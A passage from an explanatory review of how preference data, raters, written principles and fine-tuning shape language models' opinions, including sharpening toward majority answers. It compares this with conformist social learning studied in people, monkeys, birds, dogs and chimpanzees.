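A comparison records which answer the rater preferred but not why. Suppose a user wants help opening a friend's locked diary, and three raters all prefer the reply that declines. One thinks diaries are private, another thinks the user sounds jealous and may do something rash, and the third likes the shorter reply. The dataset holds three identical records. A reward model that learned to favour replies that protect privacy would fit them, but so would one that learned to favour refusals in general or short replies. These models would differ only in other cases, such as the earlier one in which the friend has gone missing.

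If raters also judge the case of the missing friend and a few long-winded refusals, fewer explanations will fit all their choices. A large and varied set of comparisons can therefore carry a good deal of information about reasons without stating any.

Commonly used preference datasets seem to contain few pairs of answers that take different stances. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, examined two of these datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and found that the chosen and rejected answers usually take a similar stance. They differ mostly in length, tone and style.

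When preference comparisons don't determine which response a reward model should favor, its pretraining can. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on two families of open models, Llama and Gemma. It finds that they reward different values and traces the differences to the pretrained models. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. So a standard that appears to come from the raters may come partly from the web pages and books used in pretraining.

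Some choices may have no reason behind them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters' answers range from stable preferences, to weak ones that the question helps create, to responses with no preference behind them. It also argues that researchers lack tools to tell these apart. Raheja and Pochhi add that pairwise choices cannot reveal how many different kinds of rater produced them. Raters would have to rank three or more answers at a time to reveal that.

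Researchers can ask raters for their reasons. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 Malaysians to judge three answers to each of 107 questions on topics from Malaysian online discussions. For each answer, three raters decided whether it was acceptable and briefly explained why. The paper's main example is the date of the country's independence, which is 1957 if the question is about the Federation of Malaya and 1963 if it is about the formation of Malaysia, with Sabah and Sarawak. A rater who accepts only one of these dates is not necessarily mistaken.

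For 79% of the questions, at least two of the three answers were acceptable to most of their raters, so a procedure that keeps only the top answer would discard one that most raters accepted. This is weaker evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints than it may seem, because the raters accepted 65% of all answers. If each judgment had independently had a 65% chance of being "acceptable", about 80% of the questions would have given the same result. The written justifications are better evidence, since some give coherent local reasons for a losing answer. Chua and colleagues did not train a model, but in ordinary preference training these justifications would never reach the reward model.

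### Raters, instructions and written principles

Raters are the most obvious source of norms in feedback. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings of answers to questions about gender from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. The researchers trained separate models on the ratings of different groups. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings did 3.4 points better on toxicity than models trained on men's.

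These differences are modest, and people within each group disagreed a great deal. The groups scored between 0.33 and 0.44 on a standard measure of agreement about toxicity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. How disagreement was handled had a larger effect than which group was chosen. Models trained on every individual rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than models trained on majority votes.

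In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) found that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and sometimes reward harmful stereotypes. Prompting the models to adopt a particular group's outlook did not fully correct this.

Raters also follow instructions, which can matter more than their own views. In one half of the HH-RLHF dataset, raters had to pick the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other half, the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then counted how often each reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help.

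| Training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed with raters on which answer was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The harmlessness model is no better than chance at recognising helpful answers, and the helpfulness model scores harmful replies higher more often than not. The combined model's result on jailbreaks falls between the other two because its input doesn't show which instruction applied to each comparison. A rater who was asked for the more helpful answer may have thought that helping a burglar is wrong, but the instruction gave them little opportunity to record that judgment. Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer rather than a single score. When they judged each answer by the low end of its range, so that it had to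 do well under both instructions, the rate at which harmful replies scored higher fell to 13.4%, with little loss in helpfulness.

Developers can also replace the raters with a model. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write a list of principles, and a model chooses which of two answers better fits one of them. These choices then train the reward model as human choices would.

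Feedback based on written principles transmits a chosen standard, whether or not most people share it. If the developers write that an assistant should not flatter people, the feedback will favour candour even if nine people in ten enjoy flattery. Ali and colleagues object that such methods bypass human disagreement and may enforce the narrow values of a small group. Halpern and colleagues note that disagreement then arises over the principles themselves, because somebody has to decide which ones to include and what happens when two of them conflict. The model that applies the principles also interprets words like "harmful" in ways it learned largely from common usage.

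Developers can choose a standard without teaching the model the reasons for it. Even if a principle states a good reason and the feedback model applies it perfectly, the comparison data record only which answer won. The model in training has to infer the reason from those verdicts, unless developers also train it on the explained principle.

### How far feedback moves a model's opinions

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning that feedback might wipe out minority preferences, which they call "preference collapse". They show that this can happen even with a perfect reward model. Without a penalty for departing from the starting model, they observe, a majority of 51% would be enough to make the model give the majority's preferred answer every time. The penalty prevents this but ties the result to the starting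 model, so an answer that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the raters think.

Collapse can lose even the answer most raters prefer, because it favours whatever was already common in the model's output. If the starting model gives answer A 1% of the time and 60% of raters prefer it, the solution at *β* = 1 gives it about 1.5% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues looked for the conditions for collapse in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They had each model write pairs of answers and compared the probabilities within each pair. The starting models mostly gave one answer nearly all the probability, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. However, a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long answer is almost always far less probable than a short one, even if both express the same opinion. Xiao and colleagues suspect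 that length explains much of the imbalance. Their experiment therefore shows a mismatch between the starting models' probabilities and the reward models' preferences, but gives no direct evidence that opinions disappear.

They also replaced the usual penalty with a reward for variety, which in theory makes the model match the reward model's preference shares. The unrestricted version made OPT-1.3B produce nonsense. A version restricted to natural-sounding text reduced the mismatch by 29% in one model and 41% in the other.

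Later experiments measured opinions directly. Bhatia and colleagues asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, at many points during post-training, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' answers quickly. When Llama-3-3B trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an earlier chatbot, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, instead raised its share of supportive answers by 15 points. Neither dataset is meant to teach political opinions.

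Bhatia and colleagues report that feedback from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF then changed little, which fits their finding that the paired answers seldom differ in stance. The change was larger on some topics, such as climate change, where the share of supportive answers rose by 20 points under the standard reinforcement learning method and by 27 under a variant of DPO.

To test feedback on clearer examples, the researchers generated pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the chosen answers supported immigration, DPO raised the share of supportive answers by 53 points. When the chosen answers opposed it, the model shifted only partway toward opposition because it had initially leaned toward support. Standard reinforcement learning barely changed the model's answers in either case until the researchers weakened the penalty, as the formula implies.

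Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, ran the closest test so far of whether training exaggerates a majority. They took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, have different majority answers. They built 11 training sets from these questions, raising one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They then trained three pretrained models on each set with supervised fine-tuning, either alone or followed by DPO, GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning), or both.

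On reworded versions of the training questions, every method exaggerated the imbalance, so a model trained on a 70/30 mixture sided with the larger group in more than 70% of its answers. Training that ended with GRPO exaggerated it least. On questions outside the training set, the models also leaned towards the larger group, but less strongly. The pattern remained when Liu and colleagues used the models' full probabilities, so it was not just an artifact of counting each model's most probable answer. Supervised fine-tuning can evidently overshoot the shares in its data, which is surprising because its loss is lowest when the model matches them.

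They also tried to undo a lean that a model had already acquired. Supervised fine-tuning on a balanced set brought even extreme models back to the middle, but balanced DPO left them close to where they had started. The DPO result matches the solution for the optimum, in which evenly split feedback multiplies the starting odds by one.

When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, the exaggeration largely disappeared, and their answers matched the mixture almost exactly. They reproduced the data more accurately, but this doesn't clearly show that they judged the questions better. A model that judged the questions on their merits would have given much the same answers whatever the mixture, although the mixture presumably also changed which arguments appeared in the training data.

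In their last experiment, Liu and colleagues removed the opinions from the training data. They had models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 ordinary test questions, such as school mathematics problems, and trained smaller models on the answers. In every combination they tried, the smaller models picked up some of their teacher's leaning on the survey questions. Worked solutions to arithmetic problems contain no argument for or against a political opinion, so the smaller models acquired the opinions from data that gave no reasons for holding them.

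## Why trained models give the commonest answer too often

Preference feedback can train a model to almost always give an answer that only a modest majority of raters prefer. But trained models also repeat their most common answer when raters have no majority view, and even when the user has asked for a mixture. Researchers call this change sharpening, which makes likely answers more likely and unlikely ones less likely.

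### A taste for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace sharpening to the raters. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before, and to judge easily read text as truer and better. Raters with this tendency will favour the more familiar of two equally good answers. A pretrained model's probability for a text is a rough measure of its familiarity, so Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

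*r*(answer) = quality(answer) + *α* × ln π₀(answer)

Here *α* is the strength of the taste for familiar text. Putting this reward into the penalised optimum from the previous section gives

π*(answer) = π₀(answer)^(1 + *α*/*β*) × e^(quality(answer)/*β*) / *Z*

If raters see no difference in quality between two answers, the change in the answers' shares depends only on the power. When *α* equals *β*, the power is 2, so a 70/30 split becomes 0.49 to 0.09, or about 84/16. A 90/10 split becomes 99/1, and an even split stays even. The more common answer gains only because it sounds more familiar. This resembles conformist transmission, in which people adopt the majority behaviour more often than its share would predict.

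However, the power applies to the probability of each whole text, and the most common text may not express the most common view. Suppose 70% of a model's answers advise telling a friend the truth, in seven wordings that each appear 10% of the time, and the other 30% all recommend a white lie in the same words. Squaring these probabilities gives 7 × 0.1² = 0.07 for telling the truth and 0.3² = 0.09 for the white lie. After rescaling so that they sum to 1, the white lie's share rises from 30% to 56%.

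To measure how much people favor predictable answers, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and the same correctness rating, and used two large pretrained models to measure how predictable each answer was. The more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of *α* was 0.57 with one model and 0.65 with the other. Each standard deviation of extra predictability multiplied an answer's odds of getting the higher rating by 1.42 or 1.47, depending on the model. In a broader check on four preference datasets, five pretrained models gave the preferred answer the higher probability 52% to 62% of the time.

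This is decent evidence that raters favour something that correlates with predictability. That may be clarity, relevance or length rather than familiarity, because two equally correct answers can differ in any of these.

A more serious problem is that the derivation in *Verbalized Sampling* uses the probability of the whole answer, but the estimates of *α* use the average per token. The two are the same for a one-word answer, where an *α* of 0.57 and a *β* of 0.1 give a power of 6.7, which turns 70/30 into more than 99/1. For a 100-token answer, the same *α* implies a power of only about 1.06, which turns 70/30 into 71/29. The account therefore predicts strong sharpening of short verdicts but much less of long replies.

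Models that judge answers in place of human raters seem to prefer predictable text too, according to evidence cited in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026). The paper also finds that post-training barely strengthens this preference for text the judge can easily predict, although the training makes a model's own writing more predictable.

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. In their example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same joke each time, but when asked once for five jokes with their probabilities, it gives five different ones. Across creative writing tasks, this kind of request made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, so post-training had evidently not erased the alternatives.

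### Asking a model for a known mixture

Nobody can say exactly how varied a model's answers to a moral question should be. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, avoided this problem by specifying in the prompt how often GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, should give each answer. They made each request 200 times in separate calls.

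| Requested shares | What GPT-4o answered |
|---|---|
| A 70%, B 30% | A every time |
| 50%, 30% and 20% for three answers | The first answer 98% of the time |
| 1 and 5 half the time each, never 2, 3 or 4 | 1 every time |
| 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% for five answers | The first answer every time |
| 1 to 5 equally often | One number 94% of the time |

The model partly followed the third instruction, as it never answered 2, 3 or 4. When the researchers reversed the first request and asked for B 70% of the time, it answered B every time. The stated percentages affected which answer it gave, but not how often it gave it.

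Separate software draws each token at random from a language model's probabilities, so the model only has to give A a probability of 0.7 to pass this test. But stating the 70/30 split raised the odds in favour of A from about 665 to 1 to about 2.5 million to 1. Users can even out a model's probabilities by raising a setting called temperature, but recovering a 70/30 split from such odds would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's maximum is 2. Jang and colleagues also had the model write a random number between 0 and 1 and use it to choose its answer. On the 70/30 request, its numbers ranged from 0.23 to 0.65, so all of them fell in the range for A.

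Jang and colleagues measured error as half the sum of the absolute differences between requested and actual shares. A perfect match scores 0, and a model that always answers A to the 70/30 request scores 0.30. Over five such tasks, GPT-4o's average error was 0.52, and seven kinds of hints, demonstrations and instructions brought it no lower than 0.43. The error fell to 0.03 when the researchers asked GPT-4o to list 20 answers in the right proportions or write out the probabilities.

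Other models miss the requested proportions by different amounts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also answered A every time when asked for a 70/30 split. GPT-5.4 answered A 77% of the time, close to the 70% target, but when asked to give five numbers equally often, it gave one number 46% of the time.

### Sharpening without preference feedback

To find out where the problem comes from, Jang and colleagues compared three pretrained models with their post-trained versions on five mixtures.

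| Model | Error after pretraining | Error after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The pretrained models were far from perfect, but post-training made all three worse. According to public descriptions, Mistral's post-training used only supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), so RLHF cannot be the only cause.

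The copies of OLMo-2 released from every training stage show in more detail when the error rose. It was 0.236 after pretraining, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after a last round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. About two fifths of the total rise came during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Each stage built on the one before, so these figures don't show how much DPO or reinforcement learning alone would raise the error.

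More training alone does not cause this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder started from the same pretrained model as the Qwen chatbot and went through trillions more tokens of ordinary next-token training, without instructions and answers. Its error was 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the pretrained model and 0.540 for the chatbot.

One weakness of these comparisons is that the prompts included three worked examples before each question for the pretrained models but none for the post-trained ones. Jang and colleagues therefore ran another test with identical prompts, adding only a fraction of the change that post-training had made to a model's parameters. As the fraction grew from zero to one, the error rose from 0.198 to 0.459 in Qwen, and from 0.236 to 0.317 in OLMo-2 after supervised fine-tuning. Adding more than the full change increased the error further in both models.

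Nobody has isolated what in supervised fine-tuning makes models give the most common answer too often. But the fine-tuning data usually contain only one answer to each prompt, often in much the same voice, so a model that matches them has little variety to learn.

### Describing disagreement but voicing one view

Jang and colleagues then tested GPT-4o on 100 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The model answered each question as 100 different personas, defined in the prompts by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The error against the real survey results was 0.46. When the researchers instead asked the model how the public's answers would divide, its estimates were still rough, but the error was less than half as large, at 0.22.

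In a smaller test with 50 calls for each combination of persona and question, 57% of the combinations produced the same answer every time. A persona with six characteristics stands for many people who disagree, so its answers should vary more than one person's would. Copying the characteristics of the actual respondents did not help (the error was 0.48). The problem was not limited to questions on which the model had poor information. Even on the 25 questions where it described the public worst, describing the public gave a smaller error (0.34) than playing the personas (0.49).

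A model could therefore estimate quite accurately that 30% of people would excuse someone for reading a friend's diary, and still condemn that person in 99 conversations out of 100. A user who asks only for a verdict would not learn that so many people disagree, but might find out by asking how opinion is divided.

Giving the most common answer too often doesn't show that a model believes the majority is right. GPT-4o also overuses one answer when no answer is correct. When Jang and colleagues asked it for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls, and when they ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52%. In the survey test, changing the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36, though none of these changes gives a reason for or against an opinion. If a persona's answer depends on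 the order of the options, getting the same answer repeatedly under a fixed order is weak evidence of a conviction.

Giving the same verdict every time can also be correct. A reason tracker should always answer no when asked whether soldiers may murder their prisoners, even if one in ten people polled disagreed. Sharpening can make a frequency tracker equally consistent, so consistency alone does not distinguish the two.

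### Losing the other side

GPT-4o could still describe views that it rarely expressed. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) found that heavy one-sided training can damage even a model's ability to recognise such views. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable options, one for each end of a cultural scale such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards each end of six such scales. They then tested the copies on new questions, including some about work and family, which they had left out of training.

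Under supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all the new questions, even if they had leaned the other way at the start. Dierking and colleagues call this default collapse. They then told the models to decide by a stated principle, such as putting personal choice first. At the start, the models could follow either side's principle, but as training went on, they increasingly gave the trained answer whichever principle the prompt stated. DPO and reinforcement learning also produced both effects. A weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model made the models harder to steer with a stated principle.

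A model might fail here because it refuses to follow the principle or because it can't tell which answer the principle supports. Dierking and colleagues checked by asking the models only which of the two answers expressed the principle. The models' ability to recognize that answer declined about as fast as their ability to follow the principle, and refusal explained only a small share of the failures. When the researchers trained the final Llama-3.1 copies on such recognition questions, both abilities rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models mostly kept their trained default. The two kinds of prompt have similar wording, so part of the recovery may come from practice with the format. Some copies could still argue for the opposing side in their own words after they stopped choosing its option, though this ability faded later.

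Ordinary post-training mixes many goals, and Dierking and colleagues don't claim that deployed chatbots have lost this much. But their result matters for whether a model can conclude that the majority is wrong, because a model cannot weigh the minority's principle against the majority's if it cannot identify which action the minority's principle recommends.

They also propose a way to prevent default collapse. Developers would specify how often each view should appear, and training would penalise the model for departing from that mix. In theory, this changes only how often each view appears, not the relative probabilities of different answers within a view. In early tests in two settings, the method moved the models closer to the chosen mix, but it does not determine what the mix should be.

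### Models that vary too much

Some models have the opposite problem: their answers vary too much. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured variety by the probability that two answers to the same question match. If answers split 70/30, that probability is 0.58. They divided the model's probability by the probability for people, so a ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself too much.

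They tested four small post-trained models on three large opinion surveys, with prompts that described a demographic group. Three of the models had typical ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was already close to the human level, at 0.99 to 1.10. On programming problems, the researchers compared the structure of whole programs. Both Gemma models were too uniform and both Qwen models were too varied, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64 across the four.

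Supervised fine-tuning on people's actual answers corrected both errors. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every model came within 10% of the human level on every survey, and on the programming problems the ratios moved towards 1 from both above and below. A model that reversed a 70/30 split would still score perfectly on matching probability, so the models' shares also need to be compared with the real ones. These came much closer too, as the typical error fell from between 0.32 and 0.76 to between 0.06 and 0.11.

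Training on small datasets sometimes made the problem worse. Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on the General Social Survey rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before falling again. This is partly because a model trained on few examples also learns chance patterns in its sample. Suppose the true split is 70/30, and two copies of a model, trained on different small samples, put the majority's share at 50% and 90%. Their average is correct, but two answers from the same copy match 66% of the time on average, compared with 58% under the true split. Because these errors cancel out across copies, they can't explain why the fine-tuned models of Liu and colleagues consistently exaggerated the majority's share.

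The correction by Skobelev and colleagues depends on data in which many people answer the same question. A model trained on such data learns something close to linear copying, which reproduces a group's opinions whether the reasons for them are good or bad.

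## Conformist learning in humans and other animals, compared with model training

The idea of linear copying comes from the study of cultural evolution, or how habits, skills and norms spread as people and animals learn from one another. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson contrasted it with conformist transmission, in which a learner adopts the majority behaviour with a probability greater than that behaviour's share in the group. Kunst and Mesoudi (2024), in *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, give the example of a society in which 60% of people eat with chopsticks and the rest with forks. A newcomer who copies a random person has a 60% chance of taking up chopsticks, while a conformist newcomer has a higher chance.

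Social psychologists usually use "conformity" to mean giving up one's own habit or opinion for the majority's, as some people did in Solomon Asch's experiments on group pressure. Someone who grew up with forks and switches to chopsticks after moving abroad conforms in this sense. A toddler who has used neither has no habit to give up, but can still show conformist transmission. Conversely, if only half of the arriving fork users switched, many of them would have conformed, but the group would not show conformist transmission because its rate of adoption would be below the majority's 60%.

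### How a small excess grows

Kunst and Mesoudi set out the standard formula for two behaviours, A and B:

P(A) = *x*^*f* / (*x*^*f* + (1 − *x*)^*f*)

Here *x* is the current share of people who do A, and *f* is the strength of conformity. The formula raises the odds in favour of A to the power *f*. When *f* is 1, the probability of adopting A equals its share, which is linear copying. When *f* is above 1, the more common behaviour gains. If everyone in a large population updates at once, a 60% majority develops as follows:

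| Round | *f* = 1 | *f* = 1.1 | *f* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 61% | 69% |
| 2 | 60% | 62% | 84% |
| 3 | 60% | 63% | 96% |
| 10 | 60% | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 26 | 60% | 99% | over 99.9% |

An *f* of 1.1 is hard to distinguish from linear copying in a single round, but over many rounds it produces near-uniformity, whereas linear copying changes nothing.

Conformist transmission also keeps groups different from one another. Suppose everyone in a town uses chopsticks, and newcomers with forks reduce the share of chopstick users to 80%. Under linear copying the share stays at 80%, and with steady immigration the town may end up like the places the newcomers came from. When *f* is 2, the share recovers to 94% after one round and 99.6% after two. If fork users became the majority, the same process would eliminate chopsticks.

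### When copying the majority pays

A learner can benefit from other people's reasons without having any of its own. Morgan, Acerbi and van Leeuwen (2019), in *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals*, note that copying the majority works very well if each individual is more likely to be right than wrong and they all decide independently. Suppose each villager has a 60% chance of judging correctly whether a certain mushroom is safe. A newcomer who knows nothing about mushrooms and copies one villager will be right 60% of the time. Following the majority of 11 villagers raises that to 75%, and following the majority of 101 raises it to 98%.

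If each villager were right only 40% of the time, the majority of 11 would be right 25% of the time, so following the majority would be worse than copying one villager. This matters for norms because a shared interest or prejudice can mislead most of a group in the same direction.

Independence is just as important. If ten of the villagers had simply copied the eleventh, all 11 would agree, but they would be right only 60% of the time. A learner who sees only the count will find their verdict more convincing than a 7 to 4 split among people who had each examined the mushroom, although it rests on one person's judgment rather than 11.

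Conformist transmission can also entrench an early error. If 45% of a group starts with the better of two practices and *f* is 2, that share falls to 40%, 31%, 17% and 4% over four rounds. Linear copying would have kept the share at 45%, and people who noticed the advantage could still have spread the better practice.

Bellamy, McKay and colleagues point out in *What is the extent of a frequency-dependent social learning strategy space* that conformity helps when the people observed face the same task as the learner and does harm when they face a different one. A practice can also persist after the conditions that made it worthwhile have changed. In *Increased initial task difficulty drives social foragers to develop sub-optimal conformity*, untrained sparrows joined groups of birds that all specialised in the same kind of food well. As the specialists used up the food in those wells, the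 other kind became more rewarding. The newcomers could open the other wells and succeeded more often when they did, yet they kept preferring the specialists' choice through all eight sessions. In an earlier experiment with an easier task, sparrows had shifted towards the alternative within four sessions.

The sparrows' mistake is the kind expected from a learner that has acquired a practice without its justification. Copying the majority can pass on a well-justified norm, but it gives the learner no way to notice when the justification no longer holds.

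### Experiments with people and other animals

To measure conformist transmission, researchers have to vary the size of the majority and see whether learners adopt its behaviour more often than its share. Claidière, Bowler and Whiten (2012) call this "hyper-conformity" and tested for it among visitors to Edinburgh Zoo in *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*. Visitors to a stand could answer questions such as "What do scientists do?" by writing or drawing on a card, for the chance of a small prize. Sixteen earlier answers hung above the stand. The researchers set the proportion of written answers at five different levels and ran seven sessions at each. After they removed scribbles and other poor answers, 738 of 1,105 cards remained.

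| Written cards on display | New cards wholly or mainly in writing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 35% |
| 25% | 61% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 75% | 78% |
| 100% | 93% |

The display had a strong effect, but the relation was nearly linear. A curve fitted slightly better, but it bent in the opposite direction from the curve that conformist transmission would produce.

The visitors weren't exactly copying linearly either. If they had been, the share who wrote would have matched the share of written cards on display, but it was higher except when every card was written. The fitted line would result if about half the visitors copied a random card and the other half followed their own taste, which favoured writing about 85% of the time. Claidière and colleagues calculate that if each session's answers formed the next session's display, even a display of nothing but drawings would gradually change to roughly 80% writing.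 A group whose members share a preference can therefore become fairly uniform without any conformist transmission.

Choosing between words and a drawing carries no social risk. Claidière and colleagues suggest that exaggerated copying might appear when people fear disapproval, which their experiment did not test.

Laboratory studies have produced more support. In one described by Morgan and colleagues, adults judged rotated shapes, saw their group's answers and could then revise their own. The revisions fitted conformist transmission, particularly when the group had more than ten other members. But participants in such studies usually see a complete tally on a screen without having to seek it out, while people rarely have that information about everyday norms, such as how many of their neighbours would open a friend's diary.

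*Potent Social Learning and Conformity Shape a Wild Primate's Foraging Decisions*, by Van de Waal, Borgeaud and Whiten, describes an experiment on conformity in the psychologists' sense. The researchers gave groups of wild vervet monkeys pink and blue corn, and taught each group to avoid one colour by making it taste bitter. Different groups learned to eat different colours. Months later, the researchers offered both colours without the bitter taste. According to the University of St Andrews' *Case Study 4*, 26 of 27 infants first ate only the colour their mothers preferred. When males moved to a group with the opposite preference, all but one adopted the new group's colour.

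The males clearly responded to their new companions, but it's less clear that they were following a majority. Van Leeuwen, Kendal and colleagues, in *Conformity and its look-a-likes*, object that nobody knew whom the males had watched before they switched. A male would also have switched if he had copied just one resident, or if he trusted residents whenever he was somewhere unfamiliar. *Processing of novel food reveals payoff and rank-biased social learning* later tracked how two groups of wild vervets learned to open peanuts. The monkeys favoured techniques that worked well and those used by high-ranking animals, but there was only weak evidence that they preferred the technique they saw most often.

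The best-known evidence for conformist transmission in wild animals comes from great tits, small songbirds, in Wytham Woods near Oxford. For *Experimentally induced innovations lead to persistent culture via conformity in wild birds* (2015), Aplin, Farine and colleagues caught two males from each of eight local populations. They taught some pairs to open a box of mealworms by pushing a sliding door to the right and others by pushing it to the left, and kept three pairs untrained as controls. Both directions worked equally well. They then released the birds and put out boxes that recorded every visitor by its electronic tag.

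In the five populations with trained birds, an average of 75% of the local birds learned to open the box, mostly with the technique introduced there. A bird opening the box for the first time was disproportionately likely to use its group's more common technique. Of 14 birds that moved to a population with the other tradition, 10 switched. The traditions persisted the following winter, although on average only 40% of the birds had been present the year before.

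Van Leeuwen and colleagues accept that the traditions exist but dispute the explanation. They object that there are no records of what each bird had seen, and that Aplin and colleagues counted acts rather than birds. If one bird pushes left six times and four others each push right once, most of the acts are to the left but most of the birds push right. Following the majority of birds has the advantage of combining several independent judgments, which one bird's repeated acts don't provide. In *Counting conformity* (2015), Aplin, Farine and colleagues replied with a reanalysis of the data and reported similar results with either count.

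In other cases, it can matter a great deal whether learners count acts or individuals. Morgan and colleagues show that if 26% of individuals perform A three times as often as the rest perform B, A makes up 51% of the acts an observer sees. Conformist learners would then spread A if they count acts, but B if they count individuals.

Germar, Sultan and colleagues (2018), in *Dogs (Canis familiaris) stick to what they have learned rather than conform*, separated the number of demonstrators from the number of demonstrations. They trained 117 pet dogs to go round a wall on one side. Before each test, a dog saw either no other dog, one dog go round the other side three times, or three dogs do so once each. The dogs' behaviour didn't differ significantly between the three conditions.

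Chimpanzees have mostly kept to what they know as well. Three earlier experiments found no evidence that they give up their own method for the majority's. In *Chimpanzees prioritise social information over pre-existing behaviours in a group context*, Watson, Lambeth and colleagues (2018) thought that details of the set-ups might explain this. In one experiment, the minority animals had allies, and in the other two they had learned to associate the majority's method with no reward or with unpleasant food. Watson and colleagues therefore trained one female in each of five groups to open a box by sliding its door one way and most of her companions to slide it the other way, with a grape as the reward for either.

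Four of the five females took up the other method, but each did so after watching only one to three companions use it, too few to know that it was the majority's. Neither the number of companions they had watched nor the number of demonstrations predicted their choices. Yet when the researchers paired chimpanzees trained in opposite methods, only one of the animals analysed tried its partner's method, in 2 of 65 attempts. Being in a group made a difference, but the females don't seem to have responded to how many companions used each method.

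An experiment with zebra finches suggests that the strength of a learner's own preference also matters. In *Conformity and individual preference shape nest material use in zebra finches*, Self, Camacho-Alpízar and colleagues (2026) measured whether each of 75 males preferred blue or yellow string. Each male then watched four nesting pairs, and the number that had built with his less preferred colour ranged from zero to four. Males were more likely to touch that colour first when more pairs had used it. Only males with weak preferences tended to build with it, and that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Self and colleagues found no evidence of conformist transmission.

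Exaggerated copying therefore seems possible in people and some birds, but it is far from a general rule of social learning.

### What an S-shaped curve can show

Much of the evidence for conformist transmission depends on the shape of the curve researchers get when they plot the probability that a learner adopts a behaviour against the share of the group that shows it. Linear copying gives a straight diagonal, while conformist transmission gives a sigmoid (S-shaped) curve that runs below the diagonal when the behaviour is rare and above it when the behaviour is common.

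Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016), in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, argued that other kinds of learning can produce the same sigmoid curve as conformist learning. They simulated populations of 100 individuals with two behaviours under ten learning rules, with 1,000 runs for each. The results from two rules with no conformist bias fitted a sigmoid better than a straight line.

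Under one of these rules, everyone copied random members of the same small set of demonstrators. Small sets are usually more uniform than the whole population. If 60% of a population does A, but four of the five demonstrators do, a learner who copies a random demonstrator has an 80% chance of adopting A. To a researcher who knows only the 60% figure, this looks like conformist transmission. Under the other rule, everyone preferred the same behaviour, and always copied it when they encountered it but copied the alternative only some of the time.

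In *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission*, Smaldino, Aplin and Farine (2018) replied that the second result was an artefact. Every simulation started with the two behaviours about equally common, and the preferred one then spread. The data for high frequencies of A therefore came almost entirely from runs in which the population preferred A, and the data for low frequencies came from runs in which it preferred B. Pooling the runs joined two lines with different slopes into a roughly S-shaped curve. When they varied the starting frequencies, the S shape disappeared.

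They reproduced the demonstrator effect but thought it unlikely to mislead anyone. The effect made a curve fit the data better than a straight line only in populations of 100 or fewer with at most five demonstrators, and they argued that field researchers should notice if all the animals are copying the same few. Aplin and Farine had worked on the great tit research, so they were also defending their own evidence.

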